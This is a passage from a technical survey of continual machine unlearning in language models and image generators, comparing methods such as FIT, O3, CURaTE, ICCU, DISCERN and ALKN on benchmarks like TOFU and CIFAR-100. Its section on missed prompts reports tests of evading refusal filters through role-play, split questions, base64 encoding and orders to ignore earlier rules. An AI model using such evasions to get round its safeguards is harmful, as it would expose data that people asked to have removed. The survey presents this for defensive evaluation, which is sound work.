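This worked well in Gao and colleagues' own TOFU test. At the third request, accuracy on the questions to be forgotten was 16%, down from 85%, while accuracy on retained authors fell by only about one percentage point. O3 trained 20 million parameters instead of 6.8 billion and added 5.6% to the computation for each answer. It was less effective at making the model forget how to classify customers' requests about work, travel and the home. At the third unlearning request, the model still classified 41%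 of the deleted examples correctly.

Belieni and colleagues got worse results when they tested O3 on smaller models. With the invented authors, utility stayed close to its original level, but the model could still predict most of the deleted text, and its exact memorisation score fell only from 0.97 to 0.84. Belieni and colleagues suggest that the detector missed questions about deleted authors, so the original model answered them. With real people, the model did forget, but its utility fell from 0.50 to 0.06. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector suited to one kind of data will work on a new kind of request.

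O3 also leaves the deleted information in the original model, so anyone who has the files can remove the adapter and recover it. Preventing such recovery is one of the main reasons for editing weights.

### Hundreds of requests

Three to five requests are too few to show how a method would perform over a model's lifetime. In *FIT*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran 300 requests in a row on five language models, four with 6 to 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. When they applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, one of the smaller models, the collapse began after roughly 25 requests.

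Their method, FIT, handles each request in three steps:

1. Filter the request. The developer divides it into chunks and compares each with material from earlier requests. If a chunk closely resembles something already deleted, FIT checks whether leaving it out would change the model's average loss on the request. If not, FIT drops the chunk.
2. Choose the update. FIT measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the numbers that represent the text. It uses random answers when sensitivity is low, NPO when it is medium, and NPO with retained data when it is high.
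3. Choose the layers. FIT switches off each layer in turn to see how much this changes the loss on the request, and then edits only the top quarter. In a model with 32 layers, that means eight.

FIT includes the first step because similar requests repeatedly lower the probability of the same common words. It checks the loss as well as similarity because requests with similar wording can identify different people, as "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" do.

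To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called PCH. It has 600 items written by a language model, divided equally among personal information, imitation copyrighted work and harmful content such as rumours. They trained each model on all 600 items, then removed 300 of them one at a time. For comparison, they trained another copy on only the remaining 300.

They score forgetting by how closely the edited model matches this comparison model on the deleted items. If F is the edited model's performance and F* is the comparison model's, the score is

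1 − |F/F* − 1|,

with a minimum of zero. If F* is 0.4, the score is 0.75 whether F is 0.3 or 0.5, so forgetting too much costs as much as forgetting too little. They score retained items in the same way. The table gives the scores after 300 requests.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: forgetting | Llama-3-8B: retained | Qwen3-14B: forgetting | Qwen3-14B: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
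| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| NPO with retained data | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| O3 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

FIT also finished ahead of ALKN, another method designed for a series of requests. On Llama-3-8B, its advantage appeared only in longer series, and both O3 and ALKN had higher scores after 120 requests. Most of the benefit came from choosing a different update for each request. FIT's scores on Llama-3-8B fell to 0.14 and 0.07 when that step was removed, compared with 0.66 and 0.63 when only the filter was removed.

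Other abilities declined unevenly, and testing only general knowledge would have missed the losses in mathematics. Qwen3-14B scored 79% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, about one point below the comparison model. It scored 74% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, more than ten points below the comparison model. The version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions lost about 11 points on GSM8K.

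FIT needed about half as much GPU memory as gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, and about twice as much as O3.

Xu and colleagues then tried to recover the deleted items by training the edited Llama-3-8B further on retained items, unrelated text or a mixture of the two, or by compressing its weights to four bits each. FIT had the best forgetting score after the mixed training and after compression, and was competitive in the other two tests. The researchers never trained on deleted items, reasoning that an attacker wouldn't have them. But someone who had kept part of a deleted book could try a stronger attack by training on it.

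Another risk is that the filter drops part of a request, so the model is never edited to remove that part. Xu and colleagues had a language model rate the sensitivity of the filtered-out material, and the average for the models they checked was between 1.5 and 2 on a five-point scale. That is low, but an average could hide a few serious mistakes.

### Styles, objects and pictures in image generators

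People make two kinds of removal request for image generators. An artist may want a generator to stop imitating their style, while someone else may want to remove one photograph but still have the generator draw similar scenes.

Lee and colleagues studied the removal of whole concepts. They used a version of Stable Diffusion that could draw 60 styles and 20 kinds of object, and removed 12 styles or 12 objects one at a time. A separate classifier checked whether each picture showed the requested style and object. They started with concept ablation, an existing method that trains the model to draw something harmless when a prompt asks for the unwanted concept. It worked well for the first request. The removed concepts stayed removed as requests continued, but within a few requests the model also lost concepts it should have kept, and by the twelfth its pictures were no longer meaningful.

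They traced the damage to drift, the growing distance between the current weights and the original ones. If D is that distance, the loss on retained concepts can change by at most about

g × D + ½ × h × D²,

where g is the size of the loss's gradient at the original weights and h is its curvature. Both are small in a well-trained model, so small edits do little harm, but the limit loosens quickly as D grows.

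Restarting from the original weights at each request and removing all the concepts so far together kept the drift nearly constant, but this takes more computation as requests accumulate. If the work grows in proportion to the number of concepts, 12 requests take 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 concept removals instead of 12.

Lee and colleagues therefore tested several ways to limit drift while handling each new concept separately:

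- add a penalty for moving far from the previous model's weights;
- edit only the weights that matter most for the concept;
- remove each concept from a separate copy of the original model, then merge the copies;
- project the update away from directions used by similar concepts.

Of the first three options, merging kept more unrelated concepts than the other two. However, averaging several edited copies weakens each edit and may bring a removed concept back, because removal tends to be all or nothing. As the weights moved gradually from the original model towards an edited one, a concept often looked unchanged until it suddenly disappeared.

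Projection was best at preserving concepts similar to the removed one, such as other styles of painting. The generator turns the words in a prompt into lists of numbers, and similar concepts have similar lists, so an edit to one tends to affect the others. Projection uses a language model to list related concepts, then removes the parts of the update that would affect them. It needs only the concepts' names, not retained pictures. Lee and colleagues recommend combining it with editing only the most relevant weights. *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025) instead uses a small stored memory to help preserve the generator's other abilities.

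*Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* removes individual pictures from an image generator and tries to stop later edits from reversing earlier ones. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. Before deleting a picture, the method makes four noisy copies of it, and during the deletion it records how the model's response to each copy changes. It then penalizes later updates that move a response back toward what it was before the deletion.

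Suppose one number in the response rises from 2 to 5 when the model forgets a picture. If a later edit lowers it to 4, the penalty is (5 − 4)² = 1. If the edit raises it to 6, there is no penalty, because the response has moved further from its old value of 2. The method also allows changes unrelated to the original movement. Later edits therefore have more freedom to make new removals than they would if the response had to stay at 5.

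After 48 removals from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method succeeded for 98.6% of the pictures, compared with 91.7% for ReTrack, the method it builds on. A removal counted as successful only if none of 16 new images copied the deleted picture and their average quality was acceptable. General image quality stayed close to the original generator's.

The results on faces were less decisive. For a generator trained on celebrity photographs, the average similarity to a deleted picture rose from 0.35 just after its removal to 0.44 after 50 requests with the penalty, and from 0.36 to 0.48 with ReTrack. The penalty therefore slowed the return of deleted pictures but did not stop it. It also made each request take about 22% to 28% longer.

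### What the operator has to keep

These methods differ in what they need from the retained data and in what they store about earlier removals.

| Method | Data used to protect other abilities | What it keeps from earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| COP | A fixed retained set | The main directions of each layer's inputs |
| FG-OrIU | Examples of the remaining classes | The main directions of the removed classes' features |
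| O3 | None | A detector for each request and scores for the deleted examples |
| FIT | A retained set, for some requests | Earlier forget text or numerical representations of it |
| Projection in image generators | Names of related concepts | Nothing |
| Penalty for reversing removals | Retained pictures | Noisy copies of up to five deleted pictures, and the model's responses |

ONPO keeps directions calculated from earlier gradients. Gradients depend on the examples that produced them, so they may carry information about the deleted text. COP's recorded directions may also carry such information, although they contain much less of it than the text itself.

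A more serious problem is that FIT's filter and the noisy pictures can leave deleted material on the operator's systems. FIT checks whether a new request repeats earlier ones, so the operator has to keep the deleted text or a detailed numerical summary of it for comparison. Some of the noisy pictures may be recognisable, because they have only about a fifth of the maximum number of noise steps. Someone who broke into the operator's systems might find the deleted material there more easily than in the model.

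Keeping such a record may be acceptable for a copyright request, since the author mainly wants the model to stop reproducing the work. For a privacy request, the record may itself be personal data that the operator has to erase. The operator could then no longer keep that deletion in effect during later edits.

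## Leaving the weights alone and retraining on a schedule

An operator can also respond to a removal request without editing the model. For each request, the operator deletes the record from the training data and adds a filter to block answers that would reveal it. The filter stays in place and the weights stay the same until the next planned training run, which leaves the record out.

The main argument for this approach is that a filter can take effect within seconds and doesn't damage the weights, however many requests arrive. A filter is also easy to reverse. If a court rejects a copyright claim, the operator can delete one filter entry, whereas an edit to the weights is hard to undo without an earlier copy of the model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) suggest handling requests in periodic retraining runs, but warn that an operator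 might still have to retrain the same model many times.

### Comparing each prompt with stored requests

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) compares the meanings of prompts and requests, so the filter can also catch rephrased questions. It uses an embedding model, a small network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings.

An ordinary embedding model may give "Where was Ana Ruiz born?" and "Where did Ana Ruiz study?" nearly the same embedding, although a request might cover only one of them. Bae and colleagues therefore train the embedding model further before the language model goes into use. They start with 6,000 questions from a public collection. For each one, another language model writes a paraphrase and two similar-looking questions with different answers, one for the original and one for the paraphrase. Training on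 the resulting 18,000 pairs moves paraphrases closer together and lookalikes further apart. None of this uses the material to be forgotten, so the operator has to do it only once.

The system, called CURaTE, then works as follows:

1. When a removal request arrives, the embedding model converts it into a list of numbers and adds the list to a store.
2. When a user sends a prompt, the embedding model converts that too. The system calculates its cosine similarity to every stored request, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.
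3. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, the language model answers normally.
4. If it reaches the threshold, the system returns a refusal such as "I don't know".

Suppose the store holds three requests, and a prompt has similarities of 0.31, 0.86 and 0.12 to them. The system refuses the prompt if the threshold is 0.8 but answers it if the threshold is 0.9. Bae and colleagues used 0.8 for two of their tests and 0.9 for the other two.

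In one test, the researchers removed 20 invented TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B in three requests. They rephrased the questions about the deleted authors, because CURaTE would catch exact copies every time. The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones after the third request, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Deleted authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
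| No unlearning | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NPO with retained data | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| O3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| CURaTE | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

In a longer test, 30 real people asked for some facts about them to be removed, three people at a time. Bae and colleagues report almost no loss on other questions after all ten stages. Each stage took 0.04 seconds, compared with about 3 to 5.5 minutes for the methods that trained the model or an adapter. The filter added 0.01 seconds to each prompt.

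### Turning requests into rules

CURaTE keeps a numerical copy of every request. *ICCU* instead summarises each batch of requests as a set of written rules and discards the original examples:

1. The operator collects requests for a while, then sorts the examples into groups with similar meanings.
2. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes one rule describing what the examples have in common. One such rule covers requests for "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents".
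3. The system saves each rule with the numerical centre of its group, and the operator deletes the examples.
4. When a question arrives, the system measures its distance from the nearest centre. If the distance is large, the model answers normally.
5. If it is small, the system adds the three nearest rules to the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. The model then classifies the question as matching a rule or not, and the system refuses any question that matches.

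Both checks are needed. With the distance check alone, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrongly refused 5.0% of the questions in MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. It wrongly refused 27.4% when the rules were used on every question, and 3.1% with both checks.

In the main test, the researchers removed hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in three rounds. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions after the last round. Random guessing would score 25%, and the researchers counted each of ICCU's refusals as a random guess.

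| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 80% | 58% | 59% | 75% |
| Gradient ascent | 26% | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| O3 | 26% | 27% | 23% | 62% |
| ICCU | 29% | 29% | 26% | 73% |

A longer series removed 100 invented authors in 20 rounds of five, which produced 400 rules. Refusal rates for authors removed in earlier rounds never changed by more than two percentage points. Wrongful refusals rose from 2% to 4% by the fifth round, then stayed at 4% or 5%. These results are encouraging, but 20 rounds is few for a service that might receive thousands of requests.

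ICCU is slower than CURaTE. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it took 45 milliseconds to check an average MMLU question and 116 to 204 milliseconds for questions on the hazardous subjects, most of which needed the second check. A request also has no effect until the operator processes its batch, so an operator who needs requests to take effect quickly would have to run small batches.

### Wrongful refusals and missed prompts

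A filter leaves the weights alone, so it can make the system less useful only by refusing questions it should have let through or by slowing the answers. Across four benchmarks, CURaTE blocked 93% of the prompts it should have, and 90% of its refusals were correct. When trained without similar-looking questions, it blocked almost every prompt it should have, but only 58% of its refusals were correct.

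The share of refusals that are correct would probably be much lower in everyday use, because few users ask about deleted material. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's million questions concern something on the filter's list. A filter that catches 97% of those and wrongly refuses 3% of the other questions would make 970 correct refusals and about 30,000 wrong ones. ICCU's results on MMLU were close to these rates, but that test includes many science questions similar to the blocked subjects. If the filter wrongly refused only 0.1% of ordinary questions, about half of its refusals would still be wrong.

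Wrongful refusals also occur mostly on questions close to the blocked subjects. When Bae and colleagues blocked 817 questions that tend to elicit false answers, the model's score on harmless questions with similar wording fell from 0.70 to 0.59, while its score on common-sense questions fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. *ICCU* also reports a difference between languages, with the filter wrongly refusing 0.6% of questions about retained authors in English but about 28% of the same questions in Chinese.

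Some prompts get through. Bae and colleagues tried to evade CURaTE in several ways after the ten-stage test:

- With a threshold of 0.8, it blocked 78% of prompts that asked the model to play a role. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised this to 96%.
- It blocked 41% of prompts that split the question into pieces, or just over 65% with the lower threshold.
- It did much worse on prompts written in base64, a code that replaces ordinary text with a string of letters and digits, because the embedding model could no longer recognise their meaning.

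ICCU still refused at least 94% of questions about deleted authors when the prompt included role-play or an order to ignore earlier rules. The researchers did not test encoded prompts. An operator could decode such prompts before checking them, or add a second filter that checks the answers. The operator could also lower the threshold, but the system would then wrongly refuse more questions.

### When editing is cheaper than waiting

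Suppose retraining a model takes 1,000 GPU-hours, editing it for one request takes 5, and the operator works in 90-day cycles. The table shows the computation needed in each cycle.

| Requests per cycle | Edits only | One retraining | Edits and one retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Editing the model takes less computation than retraining it if fewer than 200 requests arrive per cycle. This comparison leaves out any accuracy lost through editing. If each edit lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points and the losses added up, accuracy would be four percentage points lower after 200 edits.

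Many operators retrain anyway, to add new data or improve the model. Leaving out the deleted records then takes almost no extra computation, so editing the weights between retrainings only removes the data sooner. If requests arrive evenly through a 90-day cycle, the average wait without edits is 45 days. With 20 requests, the operator would use 100 GPU-hours to avoid that wait. Any damage from the edits would last only until the end of the cycle, when retraining from scratch would undo it.

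Training time adds to the wait. If a run takes 20 days and uses only the data available when it starts, the average wait rises to 65 days and the longest to 110. To remove every record within 30 days, the operator would have to start a new run every 10 days. That would take about 36,500 GPU-hours a year, compared with about 4,000 for a 90-day cycle. Few operators would use that much compute just to remove records sooner, so they need either edits or a filter in the meantime.

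The computation a filter needs depends mainly on the number of prompts, not the number of unlearning requests. Checking a million prompts a day at 0.01 seconds each would take about 250 hours over 90 days. If the filter fully occupied a GPU for those hours, it would use as much computation as 50 edits. The real figure would probably be lower, because a server can check many prompts at once. But a busy service with only a few unlearning requests might still save computation by editing the model.

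### Removing data is not the same as suppressing answers

The most serious objection is that a filter leaves the data's influence in the weights. Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal produces a model that did not learn from certain data, while suppression stops a system from producing certain outputs. If a law requires an operator to remove someone's data from a model, a filter probably won't satisfy it.

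Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training pictures all had Creative Commons licences. It could still draw Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character. A language model could also guess something about a person's health from data about similar people and details in the user's prompt.

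This matters at the end of each cycle. Suppose Ana Ruiz asks an operator to delete her blog, which mentions her bankruptcy. The next training run leaves the blog out, but a newspaper article in the remaining data may report the same bankruptcy. If the operator drops the filter, the chatbot may mention it again. That may be acceptable if Ruiz only objected to the use of her blog. If she wanted the chatbot to stop mentioning the bankruptcy, the operator has to keep the filter or find and remove the other sources. The operator should test the new model with the filter switched off before dropping any entry.

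Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. "Untraining" undoes the effect of particular examples, while "unlearning" removes the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent. They class privacy requests as untraining and the removal of dangerous knowledge as unlearning. A filter that blocks a subject can block too much for an untraining request, because it also blocks answers the model could have learned from other people's data. As with the poisoned stop signs, retraining without the known examples may not be enough for an unlearning request.

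Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to meet the retraining standard for a specified set of data, which would exclude filters. They accept that refusing to answer is often enough when the only goal is to control outputs, but they point out that data can also teach a model a general skill. For example, a developer might train a model on another company's solutions to mathematics problems without permission. A filter could block those problems while the model still used what it had learned to solve new ones. Retraining without the solutions would remove whatever part of the skill came from them, but the model would keep that part of the skill until then.

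Supporters of filters reply that many edits don't remove the data's influence either. *SoK* cites evidence that gradient ascent and similar methods often hide knowledge that an attacker can recover. It argues that suppression may be enough for a commercial product if the model no longer reproduces the material in expected use. *ICCU* defends its method similarly. This is a good reason to prefer a filter to an unreliable edit, but it doesn't count against exact or certified removal. Abdullah X reproduced the weights of a model trained without the deleted records, but still treated the model's behaviour as a separate question.

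Bogen and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to suppression, which they think is often what people really want. They cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results in the EU without necessarily deleting the underlying data. They suggest that judges and regulators should ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, not whether the result was perfect. By that standard, a filter followed by retraining seems easier to defend than a filter that stays in place indefinitely while the operator keeps training on the same data.

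### The filter's own records

Like FIT's records of earlier requests, a filter's record of what to block may contain personal data. Bogen and colleagues mention an earlier example in which Facebook asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves so that it could find and remove copies, which meant that the people most worried about the pictures had to share them again.

*ICCU* reduces this problem by deleting the original examples, and claims that nobody can recover them from the rules and group centres. But a readable rule can itself reveal information. The test with 400 rules had one rule for every five questions about the deleted authors, so many rules probably described particular people. A rule telling the model to refuse questions about Ana Ruiz's bankruptcy would disclose the bankruptcy to anyone who read it. When the system puts that rule in the model's context, a user might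 also get the model to repeat it.

An operator can encrypt the store and limit access to it, which is easier than controlling what a model reveals. The operator can also delete entries once a retrained model makes them unnecessary. Regular retraining therefore protects privacy and keeps the store small enough to search quickly.

In Bae and colleagues' tests of larger stores, a search took about 5 milliseconds with 200,000 entries. With a million entries, comparing a prompt with every entry took 623 milliseconds. A faster approximate search took 115 milliseconds but found only about 79% of the ten closest entries. If it missed the one entry that mattered, the model would answer a question that the filter should have blocked. They suggest using periodic retraining to handle many of the requests when the store grows too large.

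### Released weights

Bogen and colleagues point out that developers who build on an openly released model have to add their own filters, because filters aren't included with the released weights. The original developer can publish a list of what to block, but it can't make anyone use the list, and publishing it would reveal what people had asked to remove.

A developer therefore has to retrain or edit the model before releasing its weights. A developer that expects more requests can instead offer the model only through its own servers, where a filter can apply to every user.

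## Whether many small removals do more damage than one large one

An operator who has to remove 20 people from a face-recognition model can remove them all at once or one at a time. If both ways leave the model equally accurate, the operator can handle a series of requests by repeating a method designed for one-time removal. If the series does more damage, incremental unlearning requires its own methods, and an operator can't judge from a single removal how well a method will work over many.

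The dispute is about approximate methods that edit the weights, since exact removals leave no errors to build up. When a model loses accuracy over a series of removals, removing the same data all at once might have caused the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't show that the series did more damage. A fair comparison has to use the same starting model and the same material for both approaches, and check that both remove it equally well.

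### Removing 20 classes together or one at a time

Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100. They removed 20 of the 100 classes, chosen at random, from a network, both all at once and in smaller steps, then repeated this with nine other random groups. None of the unlearning methods used images of the remaining classes. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. H combines accuracy on the retained classes with forgetting of the removed ones, and higher is better.

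| Method | How it works | H, all at once | H, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains on the remaining classes only | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| DELETE | Imitates the original predictions with the removed classes blanked out | 0.918 | 0.048 |
| Random labelling | Trains on the removed pictures with random wrong labels | 0.915 | 0.765 |
| EWC | Limits changes to weights that matter for other classes | 0.850 | 0.058 |
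| DISCERN | Trains on artificial data for the remaining classes | 0.811 | 0.797 |
| Boundary Expand | Moves the removed pictures to an extra class, then deletes it | 0.287 | 0.388 |
| LF-SSD | Weakens the weights that matter most for the removed pictures | 0.255 | 0.448 |

DELETE was the best unlearning method in 15 of the 16 tests that removed several classes at once, but it did badly when removals were made one after another. Accuracy on the retained classes fell to 77% after five removals, 25% after ten and 2.5% after 20. In separate tests on the same type of network, removing a single class with DELETE lowered accuracy by only about 0.14 percentage points. At that rate, 20 removals would have lowered it by less than three points. Each removal therefore did more harm to a network that earlier removals had already weakened.

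Boundary Expand and LF-SSD scored higher in the series only because they removed so little when they handled all 20 classes at once. LF-SSD can make ViT-B/16 forget one class almost completely, but after 20 classes were removed at once, the network still recognised 85% of the pictures it was supposed to forget, the same as before the removal. In the series, it recognised 68%. A single large removal can therefore also fail, for reasons unrelated to repetition.

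Every unlearning method did worse in the series on the two convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. Random labelling had the best final scores of these methods, 0.519 on ResNet18 and 0.636 on EfficientNetV2-S, while retraining scored at least 0.90 on each.

The comparison doesn't hold the number of weight updates equal. Both cases had the same limit on passes over each picture, but training stopped early once accuracy on those pictures fell to chance, which could happen at a different point in each case. The results therefore compare two ways an operator might realistically handle the requests, rather than equal amounts of training.

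### How DISCERN protects the remaining classes

DISCERN, the method that Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues propose, uses synthetic replay. It replaces the missing pictures with artificial data that resemble what the network computed from them:

1. Before any request arrives, the network converts each training picture into a list of numbers, which its final layer uses to choose a class.
2. For each class, DISCERN fits a probability distribution to these lists and saves only a description of it, such as its centre and spread.
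3. When a request arrives, DISCERN draws 1,000 artificial lists from the distributions for the remaining classes.
4. It trains the final layer to classify these lists correctly. At the same time, it trains the network on the pictures to be removed, so that its predictions for them spread evenly over the remaining classes.

The shape of the distribution matters more in a series of removals than in a single one. For CIFAR-100 on both transformers, the vectors in each class have similar lengths and point in similar directions, so DISCERN uses a distribution centred on a direction. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues also tested a version that used a Gaussian for every class. It did better than the standard version at the first removal on all four networks, but worse at the second on the transformers.

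Synthetic replay alone isn't enough. Another version of DISCERN used the same kind of artificial lists but trained the network to score the removed class below some other class by a fixed margin. On ViT-B/16, its H was 0.835 when it removed the classes together and 0.024 when it removed them one at a time. But which version works better depends on the network. On EfficientNetV2-S, the fixed-margin version ended the series at 0.577, while the version in the table ended at 0.020.

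DISCERN's protection also weakens over time. The saved distributions describe the original network, but each removal changes the layers that produce the lists. The artificial lists enter the network after those layers, so they can't prevent this change. On ViT-B/16, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 85% to 78% over the 20 removals. An operator who discarded the training data without saving the distributions also can't use DISCERN.

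### Overshooting on half-forgotten answers

There is similar evidence for language models. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, removed five groups of four invented TOFU authors, using NPO with retained data. They compared the series with two alternatives:

- **Removing each group from a fresh copy of the original model.** In the series, the same removals cost more utility, and the difference grew with each request.
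- **Removing all the groups so far together.** Utility fell only mildly as the number of groups grew, but it fell steeply in the series.

Both comparisons used learning rates, which set the size of each update, chosen so that the models forgot to about the same degree, measured by how much their answers about deleted authors overlapped with the correct ones. The extra damage was therefore not just a result of more thorough forgetting.

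Wuerkaixi and colleagues give two reasons for the damage. One is that each removal reduces the model's utility somewhat, and the losses add up. The other, which they call cascading degradation, is that removing one group makes the model partly forget similar groups that nobody has asked to remove yet. Removing one of those groups later at full strength then removes too much. They found that the model's probability of answering correctly about later groups had dropped substantially before those groups were due to be removed.

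Gradient ascent is especially prone to damage from repeated removals because it pushes harder on less likely tokens. If an earlier removal has lowered a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the push is five times as strong. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that in a simple two-class model, gradient ascent changes the weights more when it has already removed a related dataset. The proof assumes the same number of steps in both cases and doesn't cover large language models.

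Their own method, ALKN, first trains a copy of the model to know the unwanted text better. It then subtracts 80% of the resulting weight changes from the model. ALKN limits the damage in three ways:

- It trains less on tokens that the model has already partly forgotten. It multiplies each token's loss by 1/(1 + e^(10(1 − p))), where p is the token's probability before the request. This factor is 0.5 when p is 1, about 0.27 when p is 0.9 and only 0.007 when p is 0.5.
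- It gradually narrows the training to 30% of the weights, favouring those that should do the least harm to retained data and that earlier requests didn't change much.
- It uses a lower learning rate for weights that earlier requests did change a lot.

The table shows results for Phi-1.5, a small language model whose original utility was 0.524. Overlap measures how much of the correct wording remained in answers about the deleted authors.

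| Request | Utility, NPO with retained data | Overlap, NPO with retained data | Utility, ALKN | Overlap, ALKN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.38 | 0.513 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.39 | 0.485 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.381 | 0.37 | 0.463 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0.35 | 0.458 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.184 | 0.32 | 0.453 | 0.33 |

With NPO, the fifth request reduced utility three times as much as the first, even though the researchers halved the learning rate after each request. ALKN kept about 87% of the original utility while forgetting about as much as NPO. Without the adjustment for partly forgotten tokens, ALKN's final utility was 0.335 and its overlap was 0.23. That version forgot more than necessary, as the overshooting explanation predicts.

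ALKN did less well when the requests covered three Harry Potter books. Its score on general text fell from 0.76 to 0.56, although the score for NPO with retained data fell to zero.

### Series that did little harm

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang et al., 2022) found that making a language model forget many samples at once degraded it substantially, and that forgetting them in successive chunks did less damage.

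Other results support the idea that removing a large batch at once with a simple method can badly damage a model. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for gradient ascent with retained data on TOFU. Removing two authors in one operation lowered utility from 76 to 67 on a scale of 100, while removing ten lowered it to 29 and removing 20 lowered it to 50.

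A long series of removals can still damage a model, even when each batch is small. In *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024), a basic unlearning method removed 320 pieces of text in ten batches from OPT, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The model's average classification accuracy fell by more than 18%, and its score on dialogue fell by 13%. Removing all 320 at once might have done even more damage, so this result doesn't contradict Jang and colleagues.

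In one test on image data, a short series of removals did almost no harm. Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, removed 4,000 random pictures, in four requests of 1,000, from a small convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. After the fourth request, its error on new pictures was 9.80%, compared with 9.84% for a retrained network. Each request took about 2.6 to 3 minutes, while retraining took about 17.

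Hoang and colleagues' method uses projection, as COP does, but protects the retained data instead of earlier deletions. Before any request, it stores a summary of each layer's inputs from the training data. When a request arrives, it subtracts the deleted pictures' share from the summary, finds the main directions of what remains and removes those directions from the weight updates. The updates therefore barely change how the network processes retained pictures, so the summary stays nearly accurate for the next request. They did not compare the series of removals with removing all 4,000 pictures at once.

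Zare Zade and colleagues tested a longer series of removals on a language model. Their method uses a copy of the model with modified attention, so that it weights earlier tokens more evenly when predicting the next one. The copy is worse at recalling specific facts but still writes grammatical sentences. They then train the original model to imitate the copy on the forget set, while training it normally on retained data. Like refusal training, this gives the model a fixed target.

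They ran three series of removal requests on TOFU: ten requests that each removed 1% of the authors, ten that each removed 5% and nine that each removed 10%. In the nine-request series, which removed 90% of the authors, the average of their utility and forgetting scores stayed close to 75 out of 100, compared with 76 after a single removal of 10%. NPO and training the model to answer "I don't know" both got much worse over the 5% and 10% series.

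A stable average doesn't always mean that a model is still useful. In the single-removal tests, another method averaged 37 despite a utility of zero, because it scored well on forgetting. An average of 75 is more reassuring, since utility must be at least 50 even if forgetting is perfect. But Zare Zade and colleagues measured forgetting only on the authors in the latest request, so the scores don't show whether the earlier ones stayed forgotten.

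A method can also appear stable because it forgets less at each request. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four successive requests to remove news articles. With the SimNPO method, the model's score on retained knowledge fell by 37% between the first and last requests. Adding a term that separates the model's internal representations of forgotten and retained text reduced this loss to 3%. But the forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60 with the added term, while it rose from 0.56 to 1.00 with SimNPO alone. After the last request, both versions had similar scores on a measure that combines forgetting and utility.

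*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) offers better evidence that a short series can work. Its method removed 400 TOFU samples in five rounds of 80, and the model's answers about the deleted authors stayed about as close to the correct wording as a retrained model's. The model still performed decently on retained authors. The paper still describes a series as harder than a single batch, because errors too small to matter in one round can accumulate.

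### What explains the disagreement

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Each request removed | Requests | Retained data during removal | Compared with one removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues | One image class | 20 | No | Yes |
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | Four invented authors | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Hoang and colleagues | 1,000 random pictures | 4 | No | No |
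| Zare Zade and colleagues | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | 9 or 10 | Yes | Not for the same total |

Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how the length of a series matters, because they measured the same networks throughout the series. The table compares H on ViT-B/16 after a series of removals with H after a single removal of the same number of classes. The classes may differ between the two cases for groups of five and ten, but they are the same for groups of 20.

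| Classes removed | DELETE, at once | DELETE, in series | DISCERN, at once | DISCERN, in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.916 | 0.357 | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| 20 | 0.918 | 0.048 | 0.811 | 0.797 |

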